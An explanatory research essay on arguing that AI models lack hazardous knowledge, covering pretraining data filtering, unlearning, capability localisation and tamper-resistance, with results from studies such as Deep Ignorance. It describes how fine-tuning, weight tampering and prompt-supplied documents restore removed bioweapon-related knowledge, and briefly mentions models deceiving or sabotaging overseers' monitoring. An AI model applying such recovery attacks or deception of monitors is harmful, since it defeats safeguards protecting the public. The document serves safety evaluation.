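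Lee and colleagues describe an argument in which a developer tests competing explanations of an observation against each other. In their example, a program keeps crashing, and engineers suspect a memory leak, corrupted data or overheating. The crashes stop when they fix the memory leak. An unfiltered twin can help test explanations for a model's failed test in the same way. If the twin passes and the filtered model fails with the same elicitation, the size of the model can't explain the difference, and weak prompting is a less likely explanation too. The filtered model could still be hiding its knowledge, but then the developer would have to explain why filtering made it start doing so.

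Lee and colleagues warn that this type of reasoning depends on expert judgment and is prone to confirmation bias. A developer that built a filter has a reason to prefer the explanation that the filter worked.

### Stronger and weaker design claims

The six-premise argument is strongest when the developer removed the material before training, because the model had no chance to learn from it. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, a capability is extremely hard to remove once a base model (one that has only been pretrained) has it.

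Capability localisation supports a slightly weaker claim, because the model did learn from the hazardous material and the developer has to show that what it learned stayed in the part that was later deleted. But localisation tolerates mislabelled documents better than filtering does, so it may be safer when the labels are poor. The developer can also test the same network with the hazardous part switched on and then off, which gives much of the information that a twin would, without having to train one.

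A decision not to train for a skill supports much less. The general training data still contains relevant material, so premise 3 is false from the start. Anthropic avoided training Claude Opus 5 on cyber tasks, but the model's cyber skills still rose. At most, such a decision can help explain why a model is less skilled than it might have been. The exception is a model that had no way to learn the skill, as GPT-2 had no way to learn audio skills.

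Suppressing knowledge after training supports the weakest claim of inability, because the developer has good reason to think the model once had the knowledge. Siddiqui and colleagues distinguish suppression, which hides a capability, from removal, which erases it. They say that training a model on examples of good behaviour or on human preferences mostly suppresses capabilities, and that methods that only steer its internal activity while it runs cannot remove them. Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge, but they cite evidence that it may leave traces from which the knowledge can re-emerge. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites work that describes safety fine-tuning as a "wrapper" over capabilities the model still has.

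Suppression also makes a test result harder to interpret. The model may fail only because it was trained to, so the design no longer helps a reviewer tell whether the knowledge is missing or hidden.

This ranking assumes that each method worked. Careful localisation can support a stronger claim than careless filtering, and a filter that fails leaves the model knowing as much as it would have without one. A developer's intentions don't affect what a model knows, so a model whose training data happens to contain no virology is as ignorant of the subject as one whose developer removed it on purpose. Intention helps the argument only indirectly, because a developer that sets out to remove a field is more likely to keep records and train comparison models that show whether it succeeded.

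### Does every design claim collapse into a test claim?

A sceptic could object that only testing the model can show whether a filter worked. If the tests are good enough to show this, the developer can rely on them alone, and if they aren't, nobody knows whether the filter worked. Either way, the design claim seems to add nothing. Siddiqui and colleagues give the objection some support, since they describe a critical open challenge in certifying that a capability is absent and didn't just fail to appear.

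The sceptic is right that design claims rest on experiments, but these can be different from the tests run on the finished model. A developer can measure a filter by running it on documents that experts have labelled and counting the hazardous ones it misses. The result doesn't depend on how well anyone prompted the finished model, or on whether that model hid the capability. Researchers can also train pairs of smaller models, with and without the hazardous material, and try hard to elicit the capability from both. This would show them what filtering does in general and give them a reason to expect certain results from a new model before anyone tests it. Littlewood and Strigini's observer needed such a reason, because a short run of tests could not justify much confidence by itself.

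The reply is limited because applying results from small models to a large one requires a further assumption about causes, and testing large models is the most direct way to check that assumption. The two kinds of evidence can also share a flaw. If the same list of dangerous topics guides both the filter and the test questions, a topic missing from the list will stay in the training data and never appear in the tests. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) records a similar defeater in a worked safety case, where two claims about inability rest on the same proxy-evaluation method rather than independent evaluations.

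In principle, researchers could avoid the problem by looking inside the model and confirming that the knowledge isn't there. Lee and colleagues include such mechanistic evidence among the types that can support claims about capability. Clymer and colleagues judged in 2024 that the available methods were not fine-grained enough to support a conservative argument that a model is safe. Without finer-grained methods, a developer still has to test the finished model, but evaluators can use the design claim to choose what to test. For example, they can ask about the topics on which the filter made the most mistakes, or give the model a textbook on the missing field and test what it can do with it.

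## Does removing the data remove the ability?

Researchers can measure what a filter does by comparing a model trained on filtered data with an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, from EleutherAI (a non-profit research group), the AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, did this in *Deep Ignorance*, published in August 2025. Each of their models had 6.9 billion parameters (weights) and was trained on 550 billion tokens of text. For some models, they filtered the training data to remove "biothreat proxy knowledge", meaning biology that is related to bioweapons but safe enough to study openly.

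### How the filter worked

Training used 500 billion tokens of web text, about 410 million documents, and then 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text, much of it from scientific papers. The filter flagged any document containing at least two of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from papers that experts had labelled as hazardous. A small classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories, could then check the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones.

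O'Brien and colleagues tried several combinations of these steps. Their "strong filter" used only the list and removed every document it flagged, 8.42% of the web documents and 9.36% of the higher-quality ones. Their "weak filter" did the same for the web text but used the classifier on the higher-quality text, removing only 4.96% of those documents. They trained the filtered models on a little of the remaining text twice, so that every model was trained on the same number of tokens. Even the filter that needed the most computation added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

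On a set of labelled test documents, the list caught 98% of the hazardous ones, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Even with the classifier, the filter discarded harmless documents, including an article about oil prices during the pandemic, an encyclopedia entry on a cancelled college basketball tournament and a programmer's question about hiding source code. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure how much hazardous text the filter missed in the training data, because labelling enough of it would have been too hard. Most of the evidence that the filter worked therefore comes from testing the finished models.

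### What the filtered models knew

The test was the biology part of WMDP, the set of multiple-choice questions that Amazon also used for its Nova models. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%, but always choosing the longest answer gives 46% on the published questions. To find the questions that were easiest to answer with such shortcuts, O'Brien and colleagues showed three other language models the answer options without the questions. They dropped the 405 questions that all three models still got right, nearly a third of the total, and kept the other 868.

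The evaluators also used a "cloze" version of the test, with 1,076 questions. They give the model each question without listing the options, then measure how much probability it assigns to each of the four answers, adjusting for their length. The most probable answer counts as the model's choice.

| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
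| Hazardous biology, cloze | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
| Plausible continuations (HellaSwag) | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |

The filtered models score at or near chance on the cloze questions but about ten points above chance on multiple choice. This is most likely because a model that sees all the options can compare them and rule some out without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues removed only the questions that all three of their test models could guess, so some guessable questions probably remain.

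One of their failed experiments supports this explanation. They had a language model rewrite the hazardous papers with false information and trained filtered models on the result, hoping to make them even less knowledgeable. Instead, the models' scores on the hazardous questions often rose. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit patterns in the questions. If training on false biology can raise a model's score, part of that score reflects something other than knowledge of biology.

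The researchers also checked whether the filtered models did badly only because the filter had removed examples of multiple-choice tests. They trained a filtered and an unfiltered model further on nearly 99,000 documents of multiple-choice questions about other subjects. Both improved by about two points on the hazardous questions, so the gap between them remained.

The cloze result is the study's strongest evidence that filtering can keep knowledge out of a model, but one reason for caution is that the unfiltered model did not know much to begin with. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training it when it got about half of the original WMDP biology questions right, and it scored only 11 points above chance on the cloze version. Llama 3.1 8B, a released model of similar size, scored 46% on the same cloze questions. So the experiment shows that filtering can keep out what a fairly weak model would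 have learned.

The second is that the filter's list of terms came from the same collection of papers used to write the WMDP questions. A filter built this way should be especially good at removing the material the questions cover. If other hazardous biology got past it, the questions might not detect that.

Scores on the general tests changed little. The strong filter lowered the score on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, by 1.7 points, and the weak filter barely lowered it. The weakly filtered model did much better on LAMBADA, but the strongly filtered one did not, so filtering may not have caused the gain.

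### Anthropic's smaller effect

In the same month, Anthropic published a similar experiment that covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as biological ones. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs of models on filtered and unfiltered data and tested them on multiple-choice questions from WMDP. Filtering lowered the score from 33.7% to 30.8%, which they report as a 33% reduction in accuracy above chance.

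A reader could easily take this to mean that the score fell by a third, but it fell by 2.9 percentage points. The 33% refers to the part of the score that guessing can't explain. Since guessing gives 25%, the unfiltered model was 8.7 points above chance and the filtered model was 5.8 points above it:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67.

The filtered model therefore kept about two thirds of the advantage over guessing, and lost one third.

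Another way to read the result is to assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly. If it knows a share k of the answers, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. On this assumption, the unfiltered model knew about 12% of the answers and the filtered model about 8%. Measuring relative to chance is reasonable, because even a filter that removed all of this knowledge would leave an expected score of 25%. But when both scores are close to chance, a small difference in points becomes a large percentage reduction. Each score has a reported uncertainty of 0.4 points. If that is one standard error, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 44%.

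By the same calculation, the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 42% of the above-chance score on multiple choice and 100% on the cloze questions. The weak filter removed 50% and 84%. The multiple-choice results of the two experiments are therefore closer than "near chance" and "2.9 points" suggest. They still aren't directly comparable, because the models, subjects and questions differed. Anthropic also chose a filter setting that caused no significant loss on any of its tests of harmless abilities, and a stricter setting might have removed more.

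Chen and colleagues also built six kinds of classifier for filtering out hazardous documents and tested them on artificial documents they had generated. The best was a prompted version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with an F1 score of 0.96. (F1 combines the share of hazardous documents caught with the share of flagged documents that are hazardous, and 1 is perfect.) A much smaller fine-tuned model came second with 0.94. Running Sonnet on the whole training set would have cost too much, so they also tried a two-step filter that used the small model and then Sonnet.

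The combined filter did not reduce the model's hazardous knowledge, although it would be expected to work at least as well as the small model alone. The score on the hazardous questions even rose slightly. Chen and colleagues suggest that real training documents differ from the artificial ones they used to test the classifiers. Both parts of the filter had performed excellently on labelled documents, so a high score on such documents can't replace a test of the model itself.

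### Supplying the knowledge afterwards

Someone may later teach a filtered model the missing subject. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their models on the hazardous papers for 10,000 steps (adjustments of the model's parameters) and about 305 million tokens. The filtered models improved but still scored below the unfiltered model at the end. Models that had learned the material and had it suppressed after training regained it far sooner. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text, which a legitimate user might do, did not change the filtered models' scores on hazardous material.

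This attack was longer than those earlier researchers had tried on comparable models. It also favoured the attacker in one respect, because the test questions were drawn from the papers used for fine-tuning. However, four such runs took only about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that a single run costs only about $50, assuming that the attacker already has suitable data and knows how to fine-tune a model.

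The data may cost much more than the computing. O'Brien and colleagues report that the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make, and they expect a collection of truly dangerous material to be harder to assemble. They also concede that little is known about how the effort spent on such a collection affects the results of fine-tuning on it. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026), Rosati, Carbo and colleagues argue from a small experiment on the *Deep Ignorance* models that the models' resistance to tampering may not come from the missing information alone.

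An attacker may not need to retrain the model, because he can put the missing information in the prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of hazardous papers. They asked for questions that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but when given it they did almost as well as the unfiltered model.

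So the filter had removed facts but not the ability to use them, as one would expect from a method that leaves general reading and reasoning intact. The experiment is weaker evidence of how much danger this creates, because a question that is trivial with the abstract in hand only tests whether the model can find an answer in a short text. The model may or may not be able to combine several long papers or explain them to a novice who is stuck. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that a person who can give the model a search tool could search for the material themselves, in which case the model may add little.

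O'Brien and colleagues found one defence that worked against supplied text, called circuit breaking. It is further training that disrupts a model's internal processing when a hazardous topic comes up. Models with this training resisted answering the questions correctly even when the supplied text contained the answer, and the training could be added to a filtered model. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models and also supplied the abstracts, every defence failed, including filtering and circuit breaking together.

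This gap is serious for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't prevent either part of the attack. A developer that keeps the weights private can refuse to fine-tune the model on hazardous papers and can restrict what its search tool returns. O'Brien and colleagues see a possible benefit in this arrangement, since the developer could give trusted researchers access to a database of sensitive papers and withhold it from everyone else.

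### Inferring what the filter removed

A model might also infer a missing fact from clues that the filter left behind. For example, a filter could remove every statement of a dangerous fact but leave ordinary laboratory protocols that hint at it. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, asked whether a language model could combine such clues during training.

The best-known experiment in "Connecting the Dots" (Treutlein et al., 2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances between known cities and Paris, which the training documents called only "City 50337". Every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres away, so no single distance gave away the answer, but together the distances fitted only Paris. The fine-tuned model could often say that City 50337 was Paris, that it was in France and what people commonly ate there, with no distances in the prompt and without writing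 out any reasoning.

The other four tasks were more abstract. For example, models trained only on the results of individual coin flips could give the coin's bias, and those trained only on inputs and outputs of a mathematical function could write down its definition. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where Treutlein and colleagues compared them. Giving GPT-3.5 up to 200 of the same observations in a prompt worked worse than fine-tuning on them. This suggests that the model made the inference during training, since it was poor at making it from a prompt.

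So a model can learn facts that no training document states. Reconstructing a body of hazardous science would be much harder, though. The models were trained on about 5,000 examples for each hidden city, all similar in form and relevant to the same unknown. Clues in real training data would be fewer, less consistent and mixed with unrelated text. GPT-3.5 had also already learned a lot about Paris, so it had to match a new label to a familiar place, whereas a filtered model would have to infer something new to it. The coin and function tasks are closer to that, but their answers are a single number or a short formula. Treutlein and colleagues call the ability unreliable, especially in smaller models on complex structures, and leave open whether it extends to more complex facts.

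Later studies also found models learning more than their training examples spell out. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) summarises several from 2025. In one, a model trained to give nineteenth-century bird names began to behave in other ways as if it were living then. In another, a model fine-tuned on insecure code could report that its code was insecure. But these results concern a model's style or its description of itself, and none shows a model recovering a hazardous fact that a filter had removed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* still lists as unknown how much innocuous data such learning would take, how good the data would have to be, and how both depend on the model's size.

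When a filtered model knows a fact it shouldn't, a simpler explanation than inference is that it may have read the fact in a document the filter missed. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* notes that early language models sometimes gained knowledge that seemed to be absent from their training data. To show that a filtered model inferred a fact, researchers would have to search the remaining data well enough to rule out that the fact was there.

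The clearest evidence from late 2026 comes from protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, as ordinary language models learn from words. In October 2026 Maiwald and colleagues trained such models with and without viral proteins. They tested how well each model predicted the effects of mutations by comparing its rankings with laboratory measurements. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, removing all viral proteins lowered the largest model's agreement by an average of 0.124 across 31 sets of viral measurements. Performance on other proteins hardly changed.

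The loss varied widely between virus families. Retroviruses accounted for most of it, with a drop of 0.342. For the family that includes influenza, the drop was only 0.018, even though the filtered model had never seen a protein labelled as viral. The filtered model may have applied what it had learned from other proteins, or the unfiltered model may have had little special knowledge of that family to lose. Maiwald and colleagues have some evidence for both explanations. In a related test, filtering tended to reduce performance most on the families that the unfiltered model handled best. Filtering also did less damage to predictions about a protein's stability than to predictions about the virus's fitness, which fits the idea that some kinds of knowledge carry over from non-viral proteins more readily than others.

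We can't infer a language model's knowledge of virology from these results, because protein sequences share physical regularities that facts in prose may not. But the results show that a model can keep much of its performance on some members of a hazardous category even after every labelled example of that category is removed from its training data, and that an average score can hide this. A developer relying on a filter should therefore report results for each hazardous topic separately.

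### Knowing facts and being able to act

Almost all the language-model results so far come from tests of factual recall. O'Brien and colleagues state that WMDP doesn't measure the ability to create a biological threat, which may also require a model to interpret images or use tools over many steps. They could not have run a realistic test of that ability on their own models, because the models handled only text and had not been given the usual training that turns a model into a fluent assistant or an agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks by itself.

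A recall test can overstate or understate what a model can do. A model that knows every answer may be useless in practice if it can't plan a project or notice that an experiment has gone wrong. Understating ability is the dangerous error for an inability argument, because a model that scores at chance may still be able to search the literature, explain what it finds and help a user work out why a procedure failed. The filters in both experiments were designed to preserve these general skills. The better a filtered model does on the general benchmarks, the more of this help it can still give once someone supplies the missing facts.

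How much the gap matters depends on the harm. Filtering can be a real obstacle to an attack that depends on a few obscure facts, but it helps less if the facts are easy to find and the hard part is using them.

Filtering also appears to work less well on tendencies than on knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models that other researchers had trained, one on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. The filtered model was only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning, but much easier to lead into harmful answers by showing it examples of them. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can block precise knowledge because that knowledge comes from a small subset of documents, whereas being toxic or complying with a bad request requires no such knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise concludes that filtering seems to work better on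 broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

This distinction affects arguments that a model is unable to scheme. Chen and colleagues propose removing research papers that describe how an AI system could deceive or sabotage its overseers from training data, hoping to make models less able and less inclined to do so. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, this might keep a model from learning how a particular monitoring system works, but would do much less to prevent deception that needs only a general understanding of people.

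To test practical ability directly, researchers could give a filtered model and an otherwise identical unfiltered model the same search tools, ask novices to attempt long, safe laboratory or planning tasks with one or the other, and compare how far they got. If the novices did equally well with both, filtering would have removed facts from the model without making it less helpful, whatever the recall scores were. Neither O'Brien and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues ran such a test, so their results are much stronger evidence that filtering reduces what a model knows than that it limits what a person can do with the model.

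## Can further training put the ability back?

Two models can fail the same questions and still differ in what a little more training would bring out. If a model's training data never covered virology, further training has to supply the facts. If the model learned the facts and its developer then suppressed them, further training only has to undo the suppression, which may take a few dozen examples. The speed at which a model learns the subject can therefore help distinguish these cases when test scores are the same.

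In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) isolated this difference experimentally. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model of the same design on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. But when they fine-tuned both on Korean for 500 steps, the bilingual model learned it much faster. A new network, trained from random weights to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The pattern was the same when they removed multiplication and division from a model that could do arithmetic.

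Evaluators who questioned the bilingual and English-only models in Korean would have seen nearly the same failures, however many questions they asked. To find out which model still had Korean in its weights, they would have needed to check the training history or try retraining the models.

### Hidden or removed?

Relearning speed is hard to interpret without a comparison. If a model relearns a subject after 100 steps of fine-tuning, the information may have been in its weights all along, or the subject may just be easy to learn. Deeb and Roger (2024) avoided this problem in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* by testing the model on facts that the retraining did not contain.

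They start from a strict definition of removal. Suppose a model has been trained to unlearn the year the World Health Organization was founded, 1948. The information is gone only if the weights after unlearning would be the same, apart from chance variation, had the true answer been 1949. In symbols, I(U(θ), Y) = 0, where Y is the answer, θ is the original weights, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I measures how much can be learned about one from the other.

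Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it. They applied unlearning to Llama 3 8B on sets of largely unrelated facts, retrained the model on 628 of them, and tested it on 157 others. Learning the date of one event doesn't reveal the date of another, so any large improvement on the 157 must come from knowledge that was still in the weights. They report a recovery rate:

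recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining).

Most of the knowledge from pretraining had survived unlearning. The recovery rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods tested, when the loss of performance on other subjects was limited to 5%. This figure slightly overstates the recovery because it includes correct guesses. If the original model scored 60% on four-option questions, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 53%, which is still 79% of the original advantage over chance.

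Invented birthdays that the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning were easier to erase. Two of the three methods brought the recovery rate below 35%, and guessing would give at least 25%. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse. If so, an unlearning method can look effective on facts inserted for an experiment and still fail on hazardous knowledge, which models mostly acquire in pretraining.

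A low recovery rate does not prove that the knowledge is gone. Each fact might be hidden in a different part of the network, so that retraining on some facts would not expose the others. The method also doesn't suit skills such as coding, where training on some examples improves performance on the rest. Slow relearning doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone either, because some defences aim to make fine-tuning harder without removing anything. Fast relearning is therefore better evidence that a model still has the knowledge than slow relearning is that it doesn't.

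### How little retraining unlearning withstands

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on another version of Llama 3 8B. They tried to recover the hazardous biology knowledge with five attacks that used only prompts and six that altered the model's weights or internal activity. The table shows four of the unlearning methods. The first three columns of figures are scores on the WMDP biology questions, where guessing gives 25%, and the last measures how well the model converses.

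| Model | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no unlearning | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Representation misdirection (RMU) | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

A test that uses only prompts can be badly misleading. On a model trained with representation rerouting, five kinds of prompt attack changed the score by at most two points, while tampering changed it by 40. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 128 examples and 16 steps. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points.

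The one method that held up, tamper attack resistance, trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, but the resulting model often had trouble writing fluently. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that a model that has lost its usefulness is not meaningfully robust. Siddiqui and colleagues add that this kind of training often fails against attacks that differ even slightly from the simulated ones.

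Work from 2026 has partly explained this weakness and reduced it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports that one standard unlearning method leaves the weights where a small change can reverse the effect. It also describes an attack that changes no weights and brings a model's score on the WMDP biology questions back to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. Researchers have responded with methods meant to survive small changes. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), fine-tuning on 60 samples raised a conventionally unlearned model's score from 26% to 63%, but left a model with the new protection at 36%. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) applies Deeb and Roger's test and also finds that less knowledge returns with its method.

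These are real improvements against small attacks, but claims of this kind have a poor record. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred at most.

### Between filtering and unlearning

A developer that has already trained an unfiltered model may not want to label its whole training set and start again. Lee, Foote and colleagues offer an alternative based on their Korean experiment. The developer makes the model unlearn the hazardous subject, then trains a fresh network to copy the unlearned model's outputs, a process known as distillation. The training text can still include hazardous documents, because the new network learns to match the unlearned model's predictions instead of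 the text itself, and so predicts those documents as badly as that model does.

In some of the language and arithmetic tests, the new network relearned the unwanted skills nearly as slowly as one trained on perfectly filtered data. The unlearning step needed labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, but the protection depended on how well that step worked. In arithmetic, RMU damaged the skills it was supposed to preserve and left more of the unwanted ones than the best method did, and distilling from the resulting model gave less protection.

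Training a new network is expensive, so Lee, Foote and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and then repairing it by distillation:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise.

When α is 0, nothing changes, and as α approaches 1, little of the old model remains. Larger values of α made relearning slower, but the repair took more compute. At the strongest setting, the repaired model resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, and used 60 to 80% as much compute. The attacks ran for up to 500 steps.

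The results were weaker on a realistic task. When Lee, Foote and colleagues applied the method to Gemma-2-2B, a released model, it slowed the return of WMDP knowledge but lowered general-knowledge scores by about 4.9% on average. Other methods had a similar tradeoff. The researchers suspect that they did too little distillation, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. That is plausible but has not been shown at full scale.

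*Beyond Data Filtering* introduced selective gradient masking, a form of capability localisation, in December 2025. The method has to start during pretraining. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, reserved a small part of each layer for what the model learned from text labelled as biology, and set that part's weights to zero after training. They switched the reserved part off while the model trained on some of the other text, so that it learned to work without it. The remaining text could change the whole network.

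They then fine-tuned several versions of a 254-million-parameter model on an equal mixture of biology and other text, until each predicted biology text as well as a model trained on the full dataset. The version unlearned with RMU needed 13 million tokens of biology, and one trained without biology articles needed 85 million. A version trained with a stricter filter, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental articles, needed 92 million, as did the one trained with selective gradient masking. The original training set contained 3.7 billion tokens, of which about 3.7%, or roughly 137 million, were biology. An attacker would therefore need about two thirds of that amount to undo the masking, but only about a tenth to undo RMU.

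*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports a different gap. In 1.8-billion-parameter models meant to lack medical knowledge, document filtering withstood only 1.5 times as much retraining as RMU. Token filtering, which removes individual medical tokens, withstood 13 times as much. The two experiments used different subjects, models and filters, and it isn't clear which difference explains the discrepancy. A developer therefore can't assume that a published multiple applies to its own model. Both experiments measured how well the models predicted text, which is only a rough guide to whether someone could use them to do harm.

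### Excluded data in biological models

Evo 2, an openly available model trained on genetic sequences, is a real case of designed inability. Its developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and related organisms) from its pretraining data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) examines whether the exclusion works in the 7-billion-parameter version. It tests whether further training on some viral sequences improves the model's handling of others, and whether the model's internal activity already carries information about viral traits before that training.

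Excluding viruses from the training data would be weaker evidence of inability if training on some viruses improved the model's performance on others, because an attacker wouldn't need examples of every virus the developer left out. It would also be weaker if the model already had useful information about the excluded viruses, since the attacker would have less to restore. The protein models of Maiwald and colleagues lost very little ability on influenza's family, which is a reason for concern and for running the retraining tests on each group of viruses separately.

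### Customers as well as attackers

Someone may restore a suppressed ability without meaning to. Hossain and colleagues distinguish malicious tampering from accidental tampering, in which a developer adapts a model for a harmless purpose and weakens its safeguards as a side effect. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) found that training on unrelated data could almost completely reverse two unlearning methods. A company that fine-tunes an unlearned model on its customer-service records might therefore restore the knowledge of biology that unlearning had suppressed.

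Filtering does much better here. Training on encyclopedia text did not restore hazardous knowledge to the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*, presumably because they had little suppressed knowledge to recover. Customers with a legitimate interest in the missing field are a harder case. A vaccine company might fine-tune a filtered model on its own virology papers, and the model would then learn some virology, however well the filter worked. Developers need to test both kinds of customer fine-tuning separately from deliberate attacks, because customers have no reason to look for a restored ability and may pass the model on without checking.

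### Stating durability as a budget

Calling a model "tamper-resistant" does not specify how much tampering it resists. To make the claim testable, the developer has to state a score that the modified model will stay below, and the data, computing and skill that an attacker may use to try to raise that score.

Skill is the hardest of these to measure, but testers can record how widely they searched for a good attack. Hossain and colleagues tried 40 combinations of training settings for each attack on each model, and Deeb and Roger searched widely to defeat a method designed to resist fine-tuning. The claim should also specify how much general ability the model must keep, since an attack that ruins the model achieves little. It should state whether the attacker may also supply documents in the prompt, because fine-tuning combined with such documents defeated every defence in *Deep Ignorance*.

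In an invented example, a developer filters virology from its training data. Specialists judge that the model would start to give a novice useful help if it scored 45% on a 1,000-question test. The filtered model scores 27%, and an otherwise identical model trained without the filter scores 70%. An outside team of two engineers spends a month trying to close the gap. They make 40 fine-tuning runs on up to 50 million tokens of virology text, using 1,000 hours of AI chip time in total. Their best run reaches 38%, with a margin of error of about 3 points. A later run on 200 million tokens reaches 52%.

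The developer could then claim that two skilled engineers with 50 million tokens of comparable text, 1,000 chip-hours and one month are unlikely to raise the model's score without documents in the prompt above 45% while keeping at least 90% of its general ability. It could not claim the same for 200 million tokens. The evidence doesn't show where between the two amounts the model crosses the threshold.

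If the developer publishes the weights, this budget is small. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, the computing costs $3,000, so the protection depends mostly on how hard it is to collect more than 50 million tokens of suitable text. One capable person could retrain the model and publish the result for attackers who lack the skill to do it themselves, and the developer could not recall the copies. The claim therefore has to cover the best-resourced person likely to share a modified model, for as long as people might use it.

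If the developer keeps the weights and sells fine-tuning as a service, it can screen and limit customers' training data and test the modified model before letting them run it. A limit of 5 million tokens would leave a tenfold margin below the tested budget if it applied to the total across all rounds of fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues warn that attackers can craft training data that gets past a provider's screening, so the developer should test its screening as well as the model. An argument that relies on these limits rests partly on control, not only on the model's inability.

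If the weights are secure and nobody outside can fine-tune the model, the retraining budget matters mainly for thieves, insiders and the developer's own later training. Retraining tests still help show whether a prompt could bring out the ability. In experiments by Che and colleagues, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of 65 models. It also matched or beat private attacks from the AI Security Institute on 60 of the 65. If a determined attempt at retraining leaves the score low, an undiscovered prompt is less likely to raise it. A high score after retraining is less informative for a filtered model, because heavy retraining can teach it the subject in a way a short prompt can't.

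## Does the inability carry over to larger and later models?

A retraining budget applies to only one set of weights. Developers replace their models every few months, usually with more capable ones, and would like the old safety argument to cover the new model. Some of the evidence may carry over, since a filter that worked once may work again. But a larger model might learn more from what the filter missed, and the next training run may bring the capability back even if the last one didn't.

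### Removable modules at seven sizes

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, by researchers at AE Studio working with Anthropic, reports the widest test of how removal behaves as models grow. Its form of capability localisation, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), gives the model a removable module for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, it predicts using both its general weights and the virology module, and training always updates that module.

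Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the general weights as temporarily frozen during training on hazardous batches. In the experiments with 800-million-parameter models, though, the researchers froze them for only about half of those batches. This was a compromise, because more freezing removes a topic more thoroughly but also makes the model worse at it when the module is on. The researchers score a model by how much of an ordinary model's training it would take to predict the same text equally well, so 0.6 means it does as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training. In a test on children's stories, always freezing the general weights gave a score of 0.69 on deleted topics and 0.88 on topics the model was supposed to keep. Never freezing them gave 0.89 and 1.04.

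The main experiments used four fields: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Each module can be on or off, so one training run yields 2⁴ = 16 configurations. The researchers mostly evaluated five of these, one with every module off and four with a single module on. They also found that the model worked with all four on, although it had never trained that way.

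The model lacks the capability only while the modules are switched off, and someone who steals the complete weights can switch the modules back on. A developer that publishes a model has to delete the modules first.

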